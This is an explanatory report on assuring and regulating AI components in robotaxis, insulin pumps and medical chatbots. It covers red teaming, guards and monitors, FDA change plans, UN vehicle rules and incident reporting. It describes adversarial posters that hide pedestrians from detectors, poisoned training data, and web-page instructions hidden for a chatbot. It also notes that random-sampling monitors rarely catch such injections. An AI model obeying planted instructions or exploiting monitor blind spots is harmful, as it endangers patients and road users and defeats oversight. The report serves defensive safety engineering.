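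A red team tries to make the system fail. If it can't, that is useful evidence only when the assurance case also states how hard the team tried. A reviewer can assess a claim such as "Three specialists with access to the model's weights searched for six weeks and found no poster under two metres wide that hid a pedestrian at 30 metres." This claim gives the threat analysis values for time, expertise and knowledge, but not a probability of attack. If the developers then train the model on the patterns the team found, the team must retest it with new ones, for the same reason that AMLAS requires verification data to be kept secret.

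A mathematical robustness guarantee covers more altered images than anyone could test. If f is the model, x an image and d a change to it, the engineers prove that

f(x + d) = f(x) for every d that changes no pixel by more than ε.

The guarantee applies to one image and to changes up to the size ε. Hawkins and colleagues note that a model's tolerance of changes of 0.06 in the pixel values of a single image is little evidence of how it will perform in rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 brightness steps. A poster can turn white pixels black, a change of 255 steps, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

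Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in 2024 these methods worked only for fairly simple systems, not for a self-driving car's object detector. They also argue that the goal should be accurate perception rather than robustness. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one photograph and in every slight variation of it is robust but inaccurate.

Proofs are more useful for models with few inputs. Hawkins and colleagues cite a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers proved that a neural network gave no inconsistent alerts. A glucose model that uses the last 24 readings is closer in number of inputs to that system than to a camera model. For each of many recorded nights, engineers might prove that errors of up to 0.5 mmol/L in every reading cannot change the forecast by more than 1 mmol/L. A doctor could interpret this result, and it would hold whether a faulty sensor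 or an intruder caused the errors, as long as no reading was off by more than 0.5 mmol/L.

### Guards and monitors

Engineers can also design the product to depend less on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, most of which include guards, components that check the AI and step in when necessary. One kind of guard is a conventional program that checks each planned manoeuvre against the car's picture of its surroundings. If the detector misses a pedestrian, that person is also missing from the picture, so the guard lets the car drive on.

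A backup guard that perceives obstacles without AI, for example with its own radar, avoids this problem. It would brake for a pedestrian in front of the poster, but it might also brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a middle layer, a second AI system built differently from the main one. This layer could change lanes early to avoid the box, so that the backup seldom has to act. The case then needs evidence only that the middle layer makes emergency braking rare, and this evidence can be much weaker than evidence that it prevents deaths. They also suggest several backups for different surroundings, such as radar with emergency braking for traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways.

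Additional sensors help only if the car combines their results well. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path.

Other monitors estimate how far to trust the model at a given moment. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for a self-parking car. It combines measurements such as fog, light and speed with engineers' knowledge of the data and model to calculate a confidence level and the uncertainty in that level. This could warn the car that its detector is unreliable in fog. On a clear day in front of the poster, however, the measurements would look ideal and the calculated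 confidence would probably be high.

### Stating confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of assurance cases. At one end, the case relies on evidence that the model is trustworthy. At the other end, which they prefer, the case relies on guards and does not count on the model being trustworthy. A company can choose a point in between, but it should say how much of its case depends on the model.

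Engineers can express their confidence in a claim as a probability based on their judgement, such as 95 per cent. Confidence in a whole case is usually lower than confidence in its parts. If a case needs six claims to be true and the engineers are 95 per cent sure of each, they can be about 74 per cent sure of all six (0.95^6), provided their doubts about the claims are independent. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent.

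At launch, a manufacturer needs confidence only in the product's first period of use. Suppose a small fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. Strong prior confidence in the design can cut the required testing tenfold, so a failure-free test of 10,000 hours can be enough. The first year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby call this staged approach bootstrapping. An AI component may not qualify for the reduction in testing, and then even 100,000 failure-free test hours would leave about an even chance of a failure in the first year.

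Bootstrapping does not work for attacks, because a first year without incidents may only mean that nobody attacked. A company could therefore give a numerical confidence for accidents and, for attacks, report what the red team tried and what the car would do if an attack succeeded.

Proposed methods of calculating confidence in a whole argument also have critics. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods and found that they could give implausible results, and that their supporters had usually offered only an illustrative example as evidence.

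### Objections to assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This bias is especially harmful when an attacker may be looking for whatever the engineers overlooked. To counter it, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that other people challenge the case. For a pedestrian detector, the red team could look for defeaters for every claim, provided it reports to someone who can stop the release.

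A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to use. That will be difficult for AI components if a safety case for a simulated road with a single pedestrian already needs 34 pieces of evidence.

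Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases suit systems with fixed specifications and predictable behaviour, whereas developers learn what a modern AI system can do only after training it. This objection applies more strongly to a medical chatbot built on another company's language model than to a pedestrian detector, which has one narrow task and weights that stay the same between updates.

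There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in the 1990s, and it still does. Companies also changed their equipment and procedures, so it is unclear from accident figures how much the safety cases contributed. A defender of safety cases could reply that the effect of following a detailed standard is just as hard to measure, and that a safety case at least makes the assumptions visible.

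Researchers could run a small study to test whether an assurance case helps reviewers find weaknesses. They could give two groups of reviewers the same pedestrian detector with several planted weaknesses, including a pattern that hides people from it, and give only one group an assurance case. That group might find more of the weaknesses, or it might trust the written argument and search less thoroughly.

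## Updates, monitoring and reporting after approval

An assurance case describes a product at one moment. After approval, attackers publish new methods, which makes old feasibility ratings too low, and the manufacturer releases new software. Security engineers want to release a patch within days, because a known weakness stays open until then. Safety engineers want to repeat their tests first, because any change can introduce a new fault. These demands are especially hard to reconcile for a trained model, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input.

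### One patch to the pedestrian detector

Suppose a researcher publishes a printed pattern that hides pedestrians from the camera-based detection model in a company's 1,000 robotaxis. The security team raises the attack's feasibility rating to high the same day. Within a week, the developers have retrained the model on images that contain the pattern. The new version detects pedestrians despite the pattern, and its overall test score is unchanged.

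When engineers change ten lines of ordinary code, they can trace which functions use those lines and retest only those functions, but they can't do this after retraining a model. A retrained model can also get the same score as the old one while making different errors. If each version misses 100 of the 10,000 people in the test images, but only 60 of those are the same people, the new version misses 40 people whom the old one found, and all 40 might be on crutches.

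To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version misses no more than one pedestrian in 100,000, the safety team needs about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss, by the rule of three. A hundred test cars that each meet ten pedestrians an hour, ten hours a day, would reach that number in 30 days. A shorter test can miss a serious but rare fault, like the one that made some Waymo cars drive past stopped school buses.

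Waiting to release an update can be less safe than releasing it early. At the same rate of encounters, the whole fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a day. If the new version fails to detect one more person in 100,000 than the old one, releasing it 30 days early adds 30 misses. If a single poster at a busy crossing makes the old version miss three people a day, waiting those 30 days adds 90. If nobody puts up a poster, waiting adds none. The engineers can narrow down the new version's extra miss rate by testing, but they cannot measure how many posters there will be.

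The company can shorten the wait by running the new version in its robotaxis alongside the old one, without letting it control the cars. The fleet then collects 300,000 encounters in three days, and engineers review every case in which the two versions' outputs differ. They will find people whom only the new version misses, but not people whom both miss, or how the rest of the car responds to the new output. Meanwhile, the company can route its cars around the affected crossings or slow them near hoardings, since engineers can check a speed limit much faster than a new set of weights.

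### Changes the FDA agrees in advance

American device law lets manufacturers settle some of these questions before an update is needed. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the device together with the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the plan should have three parts. The details for the insulin pump are illustrative.

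| Part of the plan | What it covers | Glucose model in an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What may change | Retraining every six months on new wearers' records, with the same inputs, outputs and users |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer collects data, retrains, tests and releases | No age group may get worse forecasts than before, and a version that fails stays unreleased |
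| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Better forecasts for teenagers, against a possible rise in low glucose at night |

If each new version is allowed to be up to 0.1 mmol/L less accurate than the one before it, ten updates could make the forecasts 1 mmol/L less accurate without any of them failing a test. A plan that compares every version with the one the FDA authorised prevents this, whether the decline comes from an ageing sensor or from someone adding a few false records to each round of training.

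Such a plan could also speed up a security fix, but only if the manufacturer foresaw that kind of fix. Because the plan cannot list attacks that nobody has invented, it could describe a procedure in which the manufacturer adds any harmful sequence of readings that testers find to the training data, retrains the model, repeats the accuracy tests, and searches again for the sequence that makes the pump deliver the most insulin.

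The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance separates changes that may affect cybersecurity from those that are unlikely to. Retraining a pump's model may affect it, because the new model can respond badly to readings that the old one handled well, and an attacker could exploit that. A manufacturer might still classify retraining as unlikely to affect cybersecurity because it leaves the pump's connections and encryption unchanged.

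### Fixing weaknesses in devices on sale

Section 524B requires manufacturers of connected devices to have a plan that includes a procedure for handling vulnerability reports from outside researchers. They must release patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

For an uncontrolled risk, the FDA's 2016 guidance on security after the sale, which the new guidance supplements, advises manufacturers to inform customers within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability and to fix it within 60 days. A manufacturer that meets both deadlines can avoid some of the usual reporting to the FDA, provided it knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the vulnerability and takes part in an organisation that shares information about vulnerabilities.

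These deadlines are easier to meet for some weaknesses than for others. If someone publishes a secret key that all the pump's sensors share, the manufacturer can issue new keys and test the software that checks them, and tell wearers to dose manually in the meantime. If a sequence of genuine-looking readings can mislead the glucose model, the 60 days must also cover retraining the model and checking it again on different groups of wearers. The manufacturer could first lower the cap on the night's insulin by changing one number. Some wearers would then get too little insulin, but all would be safe from a fatal overdose while the developers work on the fix.

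Mondaq lists forms of monitoring that might let the FDA accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before approval, including repeated benchmark tests against preset thresholds and regular reviews by clinicians of a sample of real cases.

Random sampling works well for finding common errors. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 1 per cent of 100,000 conversations a month, a random sample of 500 will contain about five examples. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that affects only 20 of those 100,000 conversations, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.995^20). Reviewers could improve those odds by also choosing conversations in which the chatbot read an unfamiliar page.

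### Software updates for approved cars

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. As under Regulation 155, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its management system, valid for up to three years. Before each release, it must assess and record whether the update affects safety or anything an authority approved. It must also protect the update against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the old version or to a safe state.

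If an update affects an approved system, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended. The pedestrian detector is part of the automated driving system, so retraining it could require an extension once Regulation 185 applies. Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to respond to vulnerabilities within a reasonable time. If different authorities approved the automated driving system and the cybersecurity, the manufacturer might have to explain the same retraining to both.

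The threshold for re-approving an updated system is unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the next phase of work on the driving rules will cover system updates and their thresholds. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would sit beside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Under the proposal, authorities would examine how a company handles data, development, testing and changes, and would not need to re-approve each new version of a model.

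This would get the detector's patch onto the road sooner. It resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the FDA agrees to particular changes and tests for a particular device, while the Dutch proposal relies on the company's general procedures. Because a sound procedure can still produce a bad model, an authority could combine the two approaches and require every new version of the detector to pass a fixed list of tests.

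According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on cybersecurity and software updates, whose proposed mandate runs until November 2029, may sort updates into categories. A corrected map and a retrained detector could then be handled differently. Categories based on the size of the change would not work well for models, because a small change to the weights can alter many decisions.

The 2026 rules assume that cars do not learn on the road, so every car running the same version has the same weights. Engineers can therefore replay one car's recorded images on a computer and expect the model to behave as it did on the road.

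### Monitoring cars in service

Under the 2026 rules, manufacturers must monitor their cars after approval and report events on three timescales: promptly, within 30 days and annually. The January draft covered "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft also required a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-relevant information about the driving system's performance.

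This recorder is separate from the event data recorder, which many cars already have and which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The thresholds for reporting depend partly on what triggers the event recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry groups have said that some of the triggers for heavy vehicles, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. For example, a bus that brakes hard for a cyclist may set off the event recorder even if nobody is hurt.

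Manufacturers can also look for warning signs before crashes happen. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two on a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. If the average distance shrank after an update, the manufacturer might notice the change before the first accident.

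These signs have a serious gap for the pedestrian detector, because a car calculates the time to a collision only with objects it has detected. If it passes a metre from a woman it never detected, whether fog or a poster hid her, it records no near miss. The company would need a separate source, such as a radar track with no matching camera detection, to learn of the incident.

The European Commission proposed guidance under which manufacturers analyse every occurrence but need not carry out every corrective action, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They would weigh the consequences of an occurrence against the impact of making a change. This is reasonable for a detector, since retraining it to correct one rare error may cause others.

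GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE, the engineering society, proposed treating a performance issue as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports this. Recorded frequency can understate the risk from a weakness that an attacker has just found, because the attacker can exploit it repeatedly. A weakness with one recorded event in 100 million miles could cause ten events at one crossing within days.

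### Which security events to report

The guidance on the 2026 rules also has to say which cybersecurity events belong in these reports. In 2021, the UK suggested using them to confirm that the monitoring required by Regulation 155 continued and that protective measures still worked, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A proposal for the drafting group's July 2026 meeting goes further into individual events. GlobalAutoRegs describes three changes to the earlier draft:

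| Earlier draft | Proposed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A safety-relevant control unit is compromised | Any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit | Reports start before an attack succeeds |
| Someone manipulates the control channel of the driving system | Deleted | A false command no longer has its own entry |
| Reports follow the company's cybersecurity procedure where Regulation 155 applies | Reports align with Regulation 155 where it applies | The regulation, not the company's procedure, becomes the reference |

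The first change could produce many reports. Security teams identify threats all the time, and the threat analysis of one car can list hundreds. Read literally, the wording would cover a flaw that the company's own testers found and fixed before anyone exploited it. An authority that received a report of every such flaw might overlook the few that matter.

The deletion has the opposite effect, making it less clear what the text covers. If an intruder broke into a robotaxi operator's office and sent genuine-looking stop commands, every control unit in the cars would still work normally. The earlier draft clearly covered this as manipulation of the control channel, but under the new wording a company could argue that it is covered or that it isn't.

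Reporting under Regulation 155 is also slower, since manufacturers must report on their monitoring at least once a year, and more often if relevant. A company that reported a security event only under this regulation might do so months after a collision with the same cause.

The proposal is a rewording, and the record contains no open dispute over it. The July meeting accepted many changes to the guidance, including some on reporting, but GlobalAutoRegs does not list this one among them. The UN working party has sent the revised guidance to the World Forum, which may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance explains the rules and adds no obligations, so a company and an authority could still disagree about what the regulation requires.

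The United States separates safety and security differently. NHTSA's proposed topics for its new voluntary guidance on automated driving include data monitoring and changes after deployment, but not cybersecurity, which has its own guidance. NHTSA has also asked to renew its crash reporting rules for three years, with fewer requirements and a sharper focus on safety-critical information. That should make the crash data cleaner, but narrower reports could leave out a series of harmless hard stops, which might be the first effect of someone testing adversarial patterns on robotaxis.

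### Telling an attack from an accident

These reporting rules work best if the company knows what caused an event. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian it should have detected. The table shows what investigators might find if the car stored its camera images and the messages between its programs.

| Cause | What the records show | What else investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Blurred images, no detection | Weather data and a replay of the images |
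| Printed pattern | Sharp images, no detection | The poster, and who put it up |
| Poisoned training data | Sharp images, no detection | The training images and their history |
| Intruder in the car's network | A detection that never reached the braking software | Logs that the intruder could not alter |

The last case is the easiest to recognise if the records survive. Regulation 155 requires cars to support forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks. But an intruder who can delete a pedestrian from a list may also be able to delete the log entry, so a normal-looking log is weak evidence that no attack occurred unless the car stores it where the driving computer cannot change it.

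Engineers can replay the images with the poster painted over. If the model then finds the pedestrian, the pattern caused the miss. This does not prove that anyone intended it, because an ordinary pattern can also fool the model by accident. If, as before, only one in 10 million ordinary patterns does so, and a city has 10,000 billboards that change every week, they show 520,000 patterns a year. The chance that at least one of them fools the model by accident is then about 5 per cent.

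If investigators think there was a 1 per cent chance that year of someone putting up such a pattern deliberately, an accident is about five times as likely as an attack. At 50 per cent, an attack is about ten times as likely as an accident. The images are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on how often people attack, which nobody knows. Only other evidence, such as a match with a published pattern or the same poster at three crossings, can show which it was.

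Finding the cause of a failure is harder when a car uses a single model for the whole driving task, because investigators have no list of detected people to compare with the braking command. Japan has raised this problem with the UN drafting group, along with the difficulty of reproducing such cars' decisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Investigators also need to know which software the car was running. Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval will be able to see the manufacturer's register of versions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without access, a Japanese investigator might have to ask a European authority which software version was in the car.

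Even when an attack is known to have happened, it may be unclear whether it harmed someone. The FDA describes a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. A woman who needed emergency care died after being diverted. Prosecutors had clear evidence of the attack but could not show that the delay caused her death.

European aviation now requires reports in a new category, "Abnormal behaviour of a system due to an information security incident" (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*). This brings security into the same reporting scheme as other safety events, but the person reporting must already suspect a security cause, so a misread runway marking would probably be reported as an ordinary error.

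If a car fails to detect a pedestrian near a poster and the company cannot tell whether someone designed the poster to cause the failure, it should not classify the event as an accident by default. It would then judge the event by its frequency, and one missed detection in millions of miles may not justify retraining the model. The company can test whether someone could repeat the failure at will by printing the poster's pattern and driving the car past it on a track with a dummy pedestrian. If the car fails to detect the dummy every time, the weakness needs an urgent fix, even if the original poster was an advertisement that caused the failure by chance.

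The result would also be useful to other manufacturers, because a pattern that fools one camera model sometimes fools another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party plans to work in 2027 on the exchange of information about driving scenarios. If a manufacturer shared the pattern itself, other companies' safety teams could test their cars against it, but each additional recipient would increase the risk that it leaked before every fleet was patched.
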